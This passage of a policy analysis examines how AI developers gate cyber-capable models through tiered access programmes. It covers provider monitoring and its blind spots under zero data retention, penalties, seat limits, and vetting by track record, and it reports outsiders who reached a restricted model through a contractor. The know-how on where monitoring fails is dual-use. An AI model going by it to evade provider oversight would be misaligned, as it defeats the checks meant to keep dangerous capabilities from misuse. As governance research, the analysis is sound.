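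This helps defenders, but it probably weakens some of the reasons members of a small group have to be careful. In a group of 50, each member stands out and a leak has few possible sources. People may also feel less responsible among thousands of members, as the park experiments suggested. The effect on the value of access is less clear. A security company loses an advantage when its competitors get the same model, but a power company that uses Mythos to repair its own systems loses nothing when a bank joins.

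Anthropic decided not to re-examine members for current models, but it could still review them when later models arrive. Members who expect such a review have more to lose from a poor record, provided that Anthropic considers their conduct as well as their security certificates.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It relied on automated identity checks for individuals and gave a few organisations models that refused fewer requests. In April OpenAI added more tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two main tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and developing exploits.

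Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a verified identity and a hardware security key (a small physical device for logging in). OpenAI required existing users to meet the new security rules by 1 October or lose access.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a process with more steps for organisations. The organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, then verifies the business. OpenAI makes its own checks and decides which tier, models and parts of the organisation to approve. Daybreak is off by default, so an owner has to enable it for chosen staff or projects. Organisations with Red must also enforce single sign-on.

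The two tiers differ more than their names suggest. In Blue, OpenAI removes filters that would otherwise block security requests before the model answers, but the model itself can still refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained separate models to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits:

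- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards: 1.5 percent
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0 percent
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model: 57.3 percent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0 percent

These figures come from OpenAI's own test, which measures whether a model answers, not how well. The test also leaves out the routine defensive tasks for which Blue is most useful. Still, for advanced attack techniques, nearly all the extra capability is in Red, so a holder that wants those techniques loses almost nothing if it is expelled from Blue.

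The rules for the GPT-6 generation widen this difference.

| Models | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval for this model |

Blue members therefore get nothing extra from the newest models, although OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for them too. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, their access is also worth less, which weakens their incentive to protect it.

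GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest conditions. OpenAI released it in November to selected Red customers and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a step above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber (The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*). By default, software can reach the model only from internet addresses the customer has registered, so a thief with a stolen key would also have to get inside the customer's network.

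OpenAI, like Anthropic, limits ordinary approval to internal work. In June, OpenAI set up a separate partner programme for security companies that want to build its models into products and services for others.

### Use that the provider cannot see

Many companies do not want an AI provider to store their prompts, which may contain confidential code or details of unfixed flaws. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps neither the prompts nor the answers once it has processed a request.

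This makes misuse harder to detect. Someone might ask a model to explain a flaw on Monday, write a test for it on Tuesday and make the test harder to notice on Wednesday. Each request could come from an honest defender, but together they look like an attack. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for such customers looked at each interaction separately.

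Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated checks on prompts stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until the safeguards are ready, eligible customers that already have zero data retention can continue to use it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new Private Safety Processing system looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying content. Daybreak approval does not include zero retention, and customers who have zero retention must generally set up the new system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

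If the system works, OpenAI gets much of the benefit of monitoring while the customer keeps its prompts private. But a signal without the prompts makes mistakes harder to correct. A reviewer with access to stored prompts can see that a suspicious request was part of an authorised test. Without them, the customer has to reconstruct what happened and convince the provider. A developer that offers zero retention should therefore tell customers what records to keep for a dispute.

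### Access for biologists

Approval for security work does not relax the safeguards on biology. Researchers who want to use Mythos 5.2 for biology apply through Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The model is good at tasks such as designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is useful for making medicines, but Anthropic also fears that its help in biology could contribute to dangerous weapons.

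OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. The program would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model.

A biology programme needs different conditions in one respect. It makes sense to rely less on what holders do with their findings and more on limiting who sees them. A security team that finds a software flaw can remove the danger by getting it repaired, but a laboratory that learns how to make a virus more harmful usually has no equivalent repair.

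### Ostrom's eight principles as a checklist

Research on shared resources offers a way to check what the two companies left out of their rules, although neither designed them as a commons. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom examined arrangements that had lasted more than a century, including those for Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. Their rules varied widely, so Ostrom looked for features that the successes shared and the failures often lacked, and derived eight design principles.

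| Principle | In the published rules of the two security programmes |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Present: approval names the person or organisation, and often the team or project |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Partly: conditions follow the type of work, but an individual must buy a security key for modest extra access |
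| Users can take part in changing the rules | Absent |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Absent: the companies monitor, and do not answer to holders |
| Penalties start small and grow with seriousness and repetition | Partly: OpenAI publishes some steps, while Anthropic mentions narrowing access but gives no scale |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly: holders can contact OpenAI's support team about a suspension, and rejected applicants can often try again |
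| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Absent: holders have no recognised body of their own |
| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Partly: administrators manage their own staff, but have no role in governing the wider programme |

The principles are patterns found in case studies, and Ostrom did not claim that any one of them was necessary for success. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported, but those studies were also about natural resources. The people in these cases usually lived near one another and depended on the same water or land for decades. Security firms in different countries that buy the same software service have much less in common. If an access scheme lacks one of the principles, that is therefore a reason to ask what it uses instead.

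### Monitoring by other holders

Some of the Spanish irrigators took water in turn. A farmer nearing the end of a turn might have wanted a little more, but the next farmer was already waiting at the gate. The rotation therefore let each watch the other with almost no extra effort.

AI customers cannot monitor each other like this, and confidentiality is a good reason not to let them. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor use themselves, with automated systems and human reviewers. The companies probably notice far more than other customers could, but holders have no reason to regard the monitoring as their own.

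Peer monitoring is more realistic inside an organisation, where colleagues can see each other's work. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI asks each team to name a person to run its first security task and a person to review it. A provider could make such review a standing requirement for the riskiest work, so that one employee approves what another is about to do. This control may also create an expectation among colleagues that lasts beyond any single check.

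Incident reports shared between organisations could omit customers' names. Holders would still learn how others had failed and see that the provider acts on breaches.

### Penalties that start small

OpenAI's rules for API access come closest to graduated sanctions. Automated systems can temporarily revoke access to the model when they detect suspicious activity above a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. A customer can ask for access back before the seven-day suspension ends.

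A short suspension does little to deter a holder that only weighs expected gains and losses. In the earlier example, access was worth 100 a quarter, and a 5 percent chance of permanent expulsion meant an expected loss of 45. The same holder loses about 8 from a week's suspension, so a 5 percent chance of one means an expected loss of only 0.4.

The threat of a harsher second penalty helps less than it seems. If the first detected breach brings a week's suspension and the next brings expulsion, a holder that gains 30 a quarter from carelessness will stay careless until the provider first catches it. Detection takes an average of 20 quarters, or five years, if the chance of being caught is 5 percent each quarter, and little more than one quarter if the chance is 90 percent.

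Small first penalties therefore suit duties that a provider can check nearly every time, such as replacing login codes. They also do less harm when the provider makes a mistake, because a careful holder loses 8 through a wrongful suspension instead of the 900 it would lose through expulsion. The provider can then act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance of detection. In Ostrom's cases, small fines also worked because most users already intended to comply. The fine reminded the offender of the rule and assured everyone else that cheating was noticed.

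A developer could publish a scale of penalties for breaking the conditions of access. For an expired login code, it might send a notice and allow two days to correct the problem before suspending the user responsible. An organisation that did unapproved work for a client might lose its higher tier for six months. One that attacked a system without permission would lose all access at once, because the harm is serious and the developer may never catch the next attempt. Anthropic can already take the middle step, since it has the power to narrow access, but holders cannot tell from the published rules when it would do this instead of removing them.

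### Appeals and a voice in the rules

A good appeal process would correct some of the mistaken expulsions that weaken a holder's reason to be careful. OpenAI lets customers challenge a suspension for suspicious activity, but its support staff cannot override a failed identity check or disclose details of the checks behind it.

OpenAI's rules on identity checks were stricter in August and allowed no retries or appeals. That month, the company corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited these users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In the user-forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user said they had had approved access for more than a month, lost it through the error and then failed the new check. Another user, in *Trusted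 Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, asked whether OpenAI had compared Persona's result with its own records and said they received no answer.

These are individual complaints, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for rejecting both users. But the users had no way to find out, and a holder in that position may conclude that its conduct makes little difference. OpenAI's November rules allow another attempt if the verification system offers one, which helps if a photograph was blurred but not if the applicant was wrongly judged.

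Anthropic's rules let rejected applicants reapply after a week with stronger evidence, but do not describe a separate appeal for holders whose access is withdrawn. A better arrangement would give the holder a reason for the decision, a deadline for the reply and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. The provider could withhold details that would help an attacker evade its checks. It could also suspend access during the appeal when the suspected misuse is dangerous.

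Holders also have little say in the rules. Each company alone decides what to forbid, whom to admit and when to tighten the conditions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. Customers do influence the product, however. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less partly because researchers had complained about its predecessor.

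Giving holders a vote on everything would be unwise. The Indonesian fishing groups that voted on their own limits chose lax ones, and AI customers have even less reason to be strict because most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. A panel of holders could still help decide matters they understand better than the provider does, such as how quickly a team can replace its login codes or what an incident report should contain. Hospitals and software maintainers should also be on the panel, including those without access, since weak rules put them at risk. Taking part might make members more willing to accept a rule as legitimate, as Schlager and Ostrom's account of property rights would suggest.

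### When one seat too many stops everyone

Anthropic imposes an unusual shared penalty for exceeding seat limits. If an organisation with Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number of seats is back within the limit. Each administrator counts as a seat.

A firm with 72 testers and 3 administrators, for example, has filled its 75 seats. If it adds a new tester before removing one who has left, all 75 of its authorised people lose access. They get it back once an administrator removes someone.

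The penalty is short but nearly certain, because Anthropic's system counts the seats automatically. The penalty encourages a firm to remove former employees' accounts promptly, leave a few seats empty and appoint fewer administrators. These are good security habits because every unnecessary account gives an attacker another way in.

It also encourages people to share accounts. If a firm has 80 qualified testers and 75 seats, the simplest way to keep everyone working is for five of them to use a colleague's login or ask a colleague to run their requests. The phishing-resistant login stops a stranger with a stolen password, but not a colleague willing to help. The official count stays at 75 while Anthropic loses track of who is using the model, which is worse for safety than an accurate count of 80.

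The penalty also gives colleagues little reason to watch how others use the model, because the rule controls only the number of people with access. A firm would break the limit with 76 careful testers but not with 75 reckless ones. Any sense of shared responsibility the rule creates is for keeping the staff list within that limit.

Anthropic could get the same control by refusing to activate the seventy-sixth seat and leaving the others active. A clerical mistake or a disgruntled administrator then couldn't cut off a security team in the middle of an attack. Users would still be tempted to share accounts, so the firm would also need a quick way to request more seats. The published rules set the limits at 75 and 25 but don't describe a way to request more.

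OpenAI suspends whole organisations for suspected misuse. Because everyone shares the penalty, an employer has a stronger reason to supervise its staff. The policy also encourages customers to give each user an identifier, so that one person's conduct need not stop everyone else's access. Identifiers make supervision more precise but reduce the pressure on colleagues to watch each other. For dangerous capabilities this trade-off is probably worthwhile, because knowing who sent a request matters more than relying on colleagues to notice it.

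### Which conditions could change conduct

Most of the conditions work whether or not they make anyone more responsible. The table gives the most plausible effect of each.

| Condition | How it controls or selects | Could it produce stewardship? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and business checks | Keep out impostors and make it harder for expelled users to return | A little, if people take more care under their own names |
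| Limits on permitted work | Filters and reviewers can block forbidden requests | Yes, if holders accept the limits as reasonable and apply them where nobody checks |
| Login, device and network rules | Make theft of access harder | Only if the precautions become habits |
| Seat limits | Reduce the number of people who could misuse or leak access | Very little |
| Data retention or safety signals | Help the provider detect misuse | Indirectly, by making loss of access a more credible threat, though heavy monitoring may weaken trust |
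| Separate approval to serve customers | Keeps unvetted people away from the model | Possibly, because a named company officer must sign off each of Anthropic's approved services |
| Switching reduced safeguards on for each request | Limits accidental use | Perhaps slightly, by making the user stop and choose |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Stop a user from doing further harm | Yes, if access is valuable and decisions are fair enough that good conduct protects it |

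The officer's signature is a small requirement that could help, because it gives the officer a personal reason to ask how staff are running the service. Without it, a company can lose track of what it promised on a form. The signature would be more effective if the officer had to renew it every year and confirm what had happened to the flaws the service found, since an officer who signs once and hears nothing more will soon forget about it.

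## Using track record to decide who gets more access

A company officer's promise to supervise a service is more credible if the company kept its earlier promises, so developers have good reason to look at how applicants behaved before. A good record may predict that a holder will be careful whatever kind of access it has. It may also predict that exclusive access will make this holder more careful, even if it would not do so for others. The second possibility is an interaction, because the effect of exclusive access depends on the holder's record.

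Invented figures show why the difference matters. They give incidents a year per 1,000 holders.

| | Capability open to anyone | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|
| Holders with good records | 20 | 10 |
| Holders with poor records, if there is no interaction | 100 | 50 |
| Holders with poor records, if exclusivity only helps well-run holders | 100 | 100 |

Holders with good records cause fewer incidents whether or not track record interacts with exclusive access, so a good record predicts care. Without an interaction, exclusive access prevents 50 incidents per 1,000 holders with poor records and only 10 per 1,000 with good ones. With an interaction, it prevents none among holders with poor records. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to observe both kinds of holder with and without exclusive access. A programme that admits only applicants with good records measures just one of these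 four groups, the holders with good records and exclusive access, who cause 10 incidents per 1,000.

The closest evidence for an interaction comes from the game about loco and hake, in which only fishers from the well-run associations took clearly more care with the species they held exclusively. An earlier Chilean experiment shows how well a track record predicts conduct and whether outside enforcement can make up for a poor record.

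### Union and non-union fishers

For *Exploring External Validity of Common Pool Resource Experiments*, Gelcich, Guzman and colleagues (2013) recruited 85 fishers on the central coast of Chile. Of these, 55 belonged to six unions with exclusive rights to a stretch of seabed. The researchers classed three unions as high-performing and three as low-performing, using an index of how well members enforced and obeyed the rules, how the fisheries service rated them, and how the catch limit and biodiversity had changed. The other 30 belonged to no union, had no permission to take loco, and often poached it from the unions' areas.

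Groups of five from the same community played the same loco game as in the later experiment, with a quota of 100 and up to 50 extra units each. For the first ten rounds, nobody enforced the quota. Then, without warning, the computer began inspecting two players each round and confiscating any violator's harvest. It did not wait for another player to report the violation.

The researchers made this enforcement weak on purpose. Suppose a player expects to lose *L* units because of the other four. Taking 50 extra units yields 150 − *L*, but the player has only a three-in-five chance of keeping it, while staying within the quota yields 100 − *L* for certain. Compliance therefore pays if

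⅗ × (150 − *L*) ≤ 100 − *L*,

which simplifies to *L* ≤ 25. Each extra unit costs every other player half a unit, so the other four must take no more than 50 between them. A selfish player should comply only if the others seem likely to, as in the earlier example of a programme that closes after any detected breach.

The table shows the average number of extra units that each group of five took, out of a possible 250.

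| | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 (inspections begin) | Round 20 | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing unions | 32 | 97 | 53 | 34 | 18,209 pesos |
| Low-performing unions | 129 | 238 | 69 | 139 | 12,103 pesos |
| Non-union fishers | 184 | 224 | 165 | 215 | 9,021 pesos |

A union's record predicted its members' conduct well, even though they played anonymously and could not talk. In the first round, before anyone had seen what the others did, groups from high-performing unions took a quarter as much extra as groups from low-performing ones.

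Enforcement helped the low-performing unions. Their average fell from 190 extra units in the first ten rounds to 105 in the last ten, the largest drop of the three groups. The high-performing unions went from 71 to 41, and the non-union fishers only from 201 to 178. But by the final round the low-performing unions had lost about 40 percent of their initial improvement, while the high-performing unions kept theirs. Some of the sudden drop in round 11 may also have come from the fresh start. No groups continued without inspections for comparison, so the two effects can't be separated.

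The experiment does not show that exclusive rights made the union members more cooperative. Gelcich and colleagues acknowledge that members may have been cooperative before they had any rights to manage, and some non-union fishers had stayed out because they wanted to fish without limits or did not want to share the costs. The unions' dependence on seabed species, which ranged from 3 to 75 percent of their landings, made no discernible difference. This does not settle whether people with more at stake take more care, because the game paid everyone alike and six unions are too few to tell.

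### How inspections changed the players' strategies

Hidalgo, Gelcich and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting strategies*, studied the same 85 fishers again to find out why the improvement lasted in some unions and not in others. Their study helps explain the earlier result but does not independently confirm it. They estimated how each fisher's compliance depended on what the other four had done in the previous round, first without inspections and then with them. They could do this for 77 fishers, whom they sorted into four types. The arrows show how the share of each type changed once inspections began.

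| Type | High-performing unions | Low-performing unions | Non-union fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators: mostly comply, whatever others do | 43% → 70% | 4% → 25% | 0% → 3% |
| Conditional cooperators: mostly comply if others do | 39% → 17% | 42% → 46% | 17% → 23% |
| Free-riders: mostly overfish, whatever others do | 9% → 9% | 50% → 25% | 77% → 53% |
| Negative cooperators: comply less when others comply more | 9% → 4% | 4% → 4% | 7% → 20% |

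In the high-performing unions, six of the nine conditional cooperators became unconditional ones. In the low-performing unions, eight of the twelve free-riders changed their behaviour, but six of those eight became conditional cooperators, whose good conduct depends on everyone else's.

A simplified example shows how such cooperation breaks down. Suppose that one player always complies, one never does, and three copy the average of the other four in the previous round. If the three start by complying fully, their compliance falls to 75 percent in the next round and 62.5 percent in the one after, and eventually approaches 50 percent. If two of these three always complied instead, only the third player's compliance would fall, and it would settle at 75 percent. One free-rider therefore reduces compliance much more in a group whose members copy each other.

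If a developer publishes only the breaches in its access programme, holders whose care depends on how careful others are may conclude that carelessness is normal and lower their own standards. The developer could avoid this by also publishing how many holders met every condition.

The evidence for these shifts is fairly thin. The researchers had only nine decisions from each fisher in each half of the game, and they call the study exploratory. They found that the four types were not equally common, but did not test whether inspections changed high-performing unions more than low-performing ones. Hidalgo and colleagues also note that cooperative people may choose to join well-run unions. A developer can rely more on the simpler lesson from the first study, that weak outside checks can improve the conduct of holders with poor records, though the improvement may fade.

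### Why the chance of a better category deters

Inspections in the Chilean game applied to everyone equally. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in which inspections depend on a firm's record. He wanted to explain why firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

The regulator puts each firm in a lightly inspected group or a strictly inspected one. A firm in the light group moves to the strict group if an inspector catches it violating the rules. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back.

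Suppose that complying costs *k* per period. In the light group, inspectors visit with probability *p*₁ and the expected fine for a violation is *f*₁. In the strict group, these are *p*₂ and *f*₂, and a firm that passes inspection returns to the light group with probability *u*. As before, the firm values a cost one period later at *d* times the same cost today. Let *D* be how much more the firm expects to pay, in today's money, if it is in the strict group rather than the light one.

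For a firm in the strict group, complying costs *k* − *f*₂ more than violating in this period. In return, the firm gets a chance *p*₂*u* of moving to the light group and saving *D* from the next period on. Compliance therefore pays if

*k* − *f*₂ ≤ *dp*₂*uD*.

If there were only one group, the right-hand side would be zero, and the firm would comply only if the expected fine at least equaled the full cost of compliance.

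To find *D*, consider a firm that complies in the strict group and violates in the light one. Being in the strict group costs it *k* − *f*₁ more now. It also makes the firm more likely to be there next period, by 1 − *p*₂*u* − *p*₁. So *D* = *k* − *f*₁ + *d*(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂*u*)*D*, which gives

*D* = (*k* − *f*₁)/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂*u*)).

The numbers in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) illustrate this. In the light group, a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 make the expected fine 10. In the strict group, a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300 make it 150. If compliance costs 200, *d* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.9, then *D* is 277. Complying in the strict group costs the firm an extra 50 today, but the chance of moving to the light group is worth 112, so the firm complies. If *u* is only 0.1,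 the chance is worth 26 and the firm violates. The prospect of a better category therefore deters violations only if a firm that complies is likely to reach it.

The model also implies that this firm will behave well under strict inspection in order to reach the light group, where it can cheat again. A violation there saves it 200 and costs it only about 60, of which 10 is expected fines and the rest is the risk of stricter treatment. Overall, it complies only about 31 percent of the time.

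*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that sorting firms this way doesn't help a regulator who wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays no fines in either group, so moving it to the strict group is no threat. The fines and inspections in the light group must therefore be enough on their own to make every firm comply. Friesen also derives a cheaper scheme that moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the light group. Every firm in the light group then violates the rules, which might be tolerable for a minor pollutant but not for a model that writes attack tools.

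### Testing the model

*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's scheme, Friesen's scheme and purely random audits in a laboratory experiment. No scheme was best in every respect, because there was a trade-off between increasing compliance and reducing inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Cason and Gangadharan reported that participants complied 12 percent of the time in the light group and 75 percent in the strict one. The theory predicted zero and 100 percent, so it got the direction right but overstated the difference.

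Clark and colleagues labelled the choices neutrally, as Option A and Option B. Cason and Gangadharan used words such as "comply" and "violate" with 114 students, and found similar rates of 11 and 63 percent in the version closest to Clark's experiment. Violations rose when compliance cost more or promotion became less likely, though less abruptly than the theory predicts. The students tended to choose the more profitable option, but not always.

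Regulators outside the laboratory also seem to gain from using track records. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies American air-pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face higher fines and may become "high priority violators". It estimates that ending this escalation would raise pollution damage by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. The figure comes from a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, so it holds only if that model is roughly right.

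Cason and Gangadharan also describe an earlier tax experiment by James Alm and colleagues that suggests a better response to a detected breach. When auditors who caught a participant cheating then checked future returns, participants could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for two periods. Checking past returns produced more compliance, because participants couldn't correct those. Pollution inspectors usually can't measure last year's emissions, but an AI provider that keeps logs can review what a holder did before the breach.

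### What an admission check can achieve

A developer has to make its first access decision before it has any logs to review. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 5 percent are careless, and the developer's check passes 90 percent of careful applicants and 30 percent of careless ones.

| | Careful | Careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 8,550 | 150 | 8,700 |
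| Turned away | 950 | 350 | 1,300 |

The check cuts the share of careless people from 5 percent of applicants to 1.7 percent of holders. It also rejects 950 careful people, who make up 73 percent of rejections. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is careless, and other developers should not treat it as proof.

The check may have only a small effect on incidents. If careful holders again cause 20 incidents a year per 1,000 and careless ones 100, the check lowers the overall rate only from 24 to about 21. Careful holders cause most of the incidents either way because there are many more of them. The developer would reduce ordinary mistakes more by making the tool safer for everyone.

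The check is more useful when careless holders are far more dangerous than the rest, but then even a few of them may be too many. Suppose each careless holder has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking a tool that could shut down hospitals. At least one leak is almost certain with 500 careless holders, and the chance is still 78 percent with 150. A second check with the same pass rates would leave 45 careless holders and a 36 percent chance of a leak if it used different evidence, but it would raise the total number of careful applicants turned away to 1,805. If a single leak would be a disaster, the developer needs to limit what any holder can leak, however good the vetting is.

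### Skill and restraint in the evidence

How well a real check separates careful from careless applicants depends on the evidence it uses. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks an established testing firm for only one item from a list that includes a recent CVE credit (recognition in a public catalogue for reporting a software flaw) and certain industry accreditations. A smaller firm that has none of these must provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. A company's own red team must show that the company has a security programme, confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's expertise.

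| Evidence | What it shows about skill | What it shows about restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Recent CVE credit | The firm can find real flaws | It reported at least one, though it may have kept or sold others |
| Testers' certifications | Those people have passed a test of attack techniques | Very little |
| One year of business registration | Nothing | Very little, though it makes disposable companies slower to set up |
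| Paid bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for 12 months | Little about the company's own testers | The company invites bad news about its products, but may not act on it |
| Client reference or test report from the past 12 months | The firm can do the work | It worked with permission at least once, for a client it chose to name |

Most of these items are better evidence of skill than of restraint. Skill matters because an incompetent tester can break a system by accident and is unlikely to find much worth repairing. But a skilled criminal could report one flaw to earn a credit and keep the next ten secret. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. This makes a record harder to fake, but it doesn't make a genuine record better evidence of restraint.

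Medicine offers some evidence that past conduct is worth asking about separately. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors whom American state boards had disciplined with 469 others from the same schools and graduation years. The disciplined doctors were three times as likely to have behaved unprofessionally in medical school, according to UCSF's *Disciplined Physicians Showed Warning Signs in Medical School* (2005). California Healthline's *Disciplinary Actions Against Physicians Linked With Unprofessional Behaviors in Medical School* reports that such behaviour predicted discipline better than grades and test scores did. Discipline is rare, though, so most students with a record of unprofessional behaviour would never face a medical board. Past misconduct is therefore a better reason to supervise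 an applicant more closely than to ban them permanently.

When OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work in February, it looked for teams with a record of both finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Fixing vulnerabilities is closer to responsible use, as defined earlier, than finding them. A developer could ask an applicant when it reported its last ten flaws and when they were fixed. It could also ask whether another provider had ever suspended the applicant, and why. Anthropic's published list includes neither question.

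### Newcomers and probation

Any test of past work favours those who have already had the chance to do some. A new firm with excellent testers must wait a year to satisfy Anthropic's registration rule, unless it earns a CVE credit or accreditation first. An independent researcher with twenty credits can't get Red Team Access without applying through an organisation. Meanwhile, established firms gain experience with the best models, which further improves their records.

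A probationary tier would let newcomers build a record. Anthropic already has part of one, because eligible organisations with Defense Access can keep it while they apply for more access. But Anthropic does not list good conduct in the lower tier as evidence for Red Team Access. If it did, organisations in that tier would also have a stronger reason to be careful.

The incentive condition shows how much the prospect of promotion strengthens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the lower tier is worth 20 a quarter, the upper tier is worth 100, and the provider detects 5 percent of careless acts, as before. Without the prospect of promotion, a lower-tier member will forgo gains from carelessness of up to 9. If four clean quarters earn promotion, future access is worth about 705 at the start, and the member will forgo gains of up to 35. The promise has to be credible, as in Harrington's model,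 because a member who thinks promotion depends on the developer's mood has little reason to count on it.

A clean quarter is also more informative if the developer defines it by routine duties rather than serious incidents, which are too rare to reveal much. If each careless holder causes 0.1 incidents a year and each careful one 0.02, an incident-free year lowers the probability that a holder is careless only from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. If careless holders miss a weekly security task one week in ten and careful ones one week in a hundred, twelve weeks without a miss lower that probability from 5 percent to 1.6 percent. About 11 percent of careful holders would also miss at least one task in that time, so a single miss should extend the probation rather than end it.

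Remembering to replace login keys has been one sign that a holder is careful. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant login there too. This is the right choice, because an automatic control is better than relying on holders to remember. But Anthropic will need to look for other signs of care, such as how quickly a holder answers a security notice or removes a former employee's account.

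Whatever duties probation imposes, someone who plans to misuse the upper tier can behave perfectly for a year to get there. A criminal might also buy a company with a good record, or the careful staff who earned the record might leave. Anthropic reduces the problem of staff leaving by tying its higher tiers to the team named in the application, but the developer would also need to renew its approval when the owners or most of the team change.

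### When trust brings less scrutiny

Regulators often reward a good record with fewer inspections. This saves effort and spares careful firms some trouble, and it makes sense if a trusted firm can do no more harm than any other. But a holder that moves up a tier can do more harm, because it gets a more dangerous capability.

In the probation example, the newcomer will forgo gains of up to 35. Suppose promotion raises the value of the holder's future access to 900 but also halves monitoring, so the provider detects only 2.5 percent of careless acts. The holder will then forgo gains of only up to 22.5. A holder that could gain 30 from a shortcut would therefore be careful on probation but careless after promotion. If monitoring had stayed the same, it would forgo gains of up to 45 and remain careful.

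Holders may also gain more from misuse at higher tiers. A clean record shows that a holder resisted the temptations it had, but a holder with a tool that reviews code may have had very little to gain from misuse. The record is much weaker evidence of what the same holder would do with working attacks on a bank. The same problem arises when a developer gives existing members a much more capable model, even if they stay in the same tier.

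A developer can reward a good record without weakening detection by offering quicker decisions, fewer forms, more seats or earlier access to new models, while still checking what holders do with their access. It can also pick some trusted holders at random each quarter for a full review, as Friesen's scheme does, and keep monitoring the rest. The two large security programmes already set stricter login and device rules for their higher tiers. They should also monitor those tiers more closely, particularly in the first months after a promotion, when the holder has a new capability and no record of using it.

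## Recognising how restricted access fails

Closer monitoring of promoted holders would not catch people who gain access without applying. In April 2026 a handful of outsiders used Anthropic's most restricted model for two weeks before the public heard about it. Restricted access can also fail when approved holders are careless or abusive, when the developer loses control of its own models, or when whoever allocates access chooses holders for bad reasons. A failure is an argument against restricting access only if the restriction caused it, rather than merely failing to prevent it.

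### Access that reaches outsiders

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview through the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group had given the journalists screenshots and a live demonstration, and someone employed by a contractor appeared to have helped the group.

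The group built simple websites and carried out no cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. This account of harmless use comes from people with a reason to play the matter down. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Two days after the story broke, the group reportedly still had access. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

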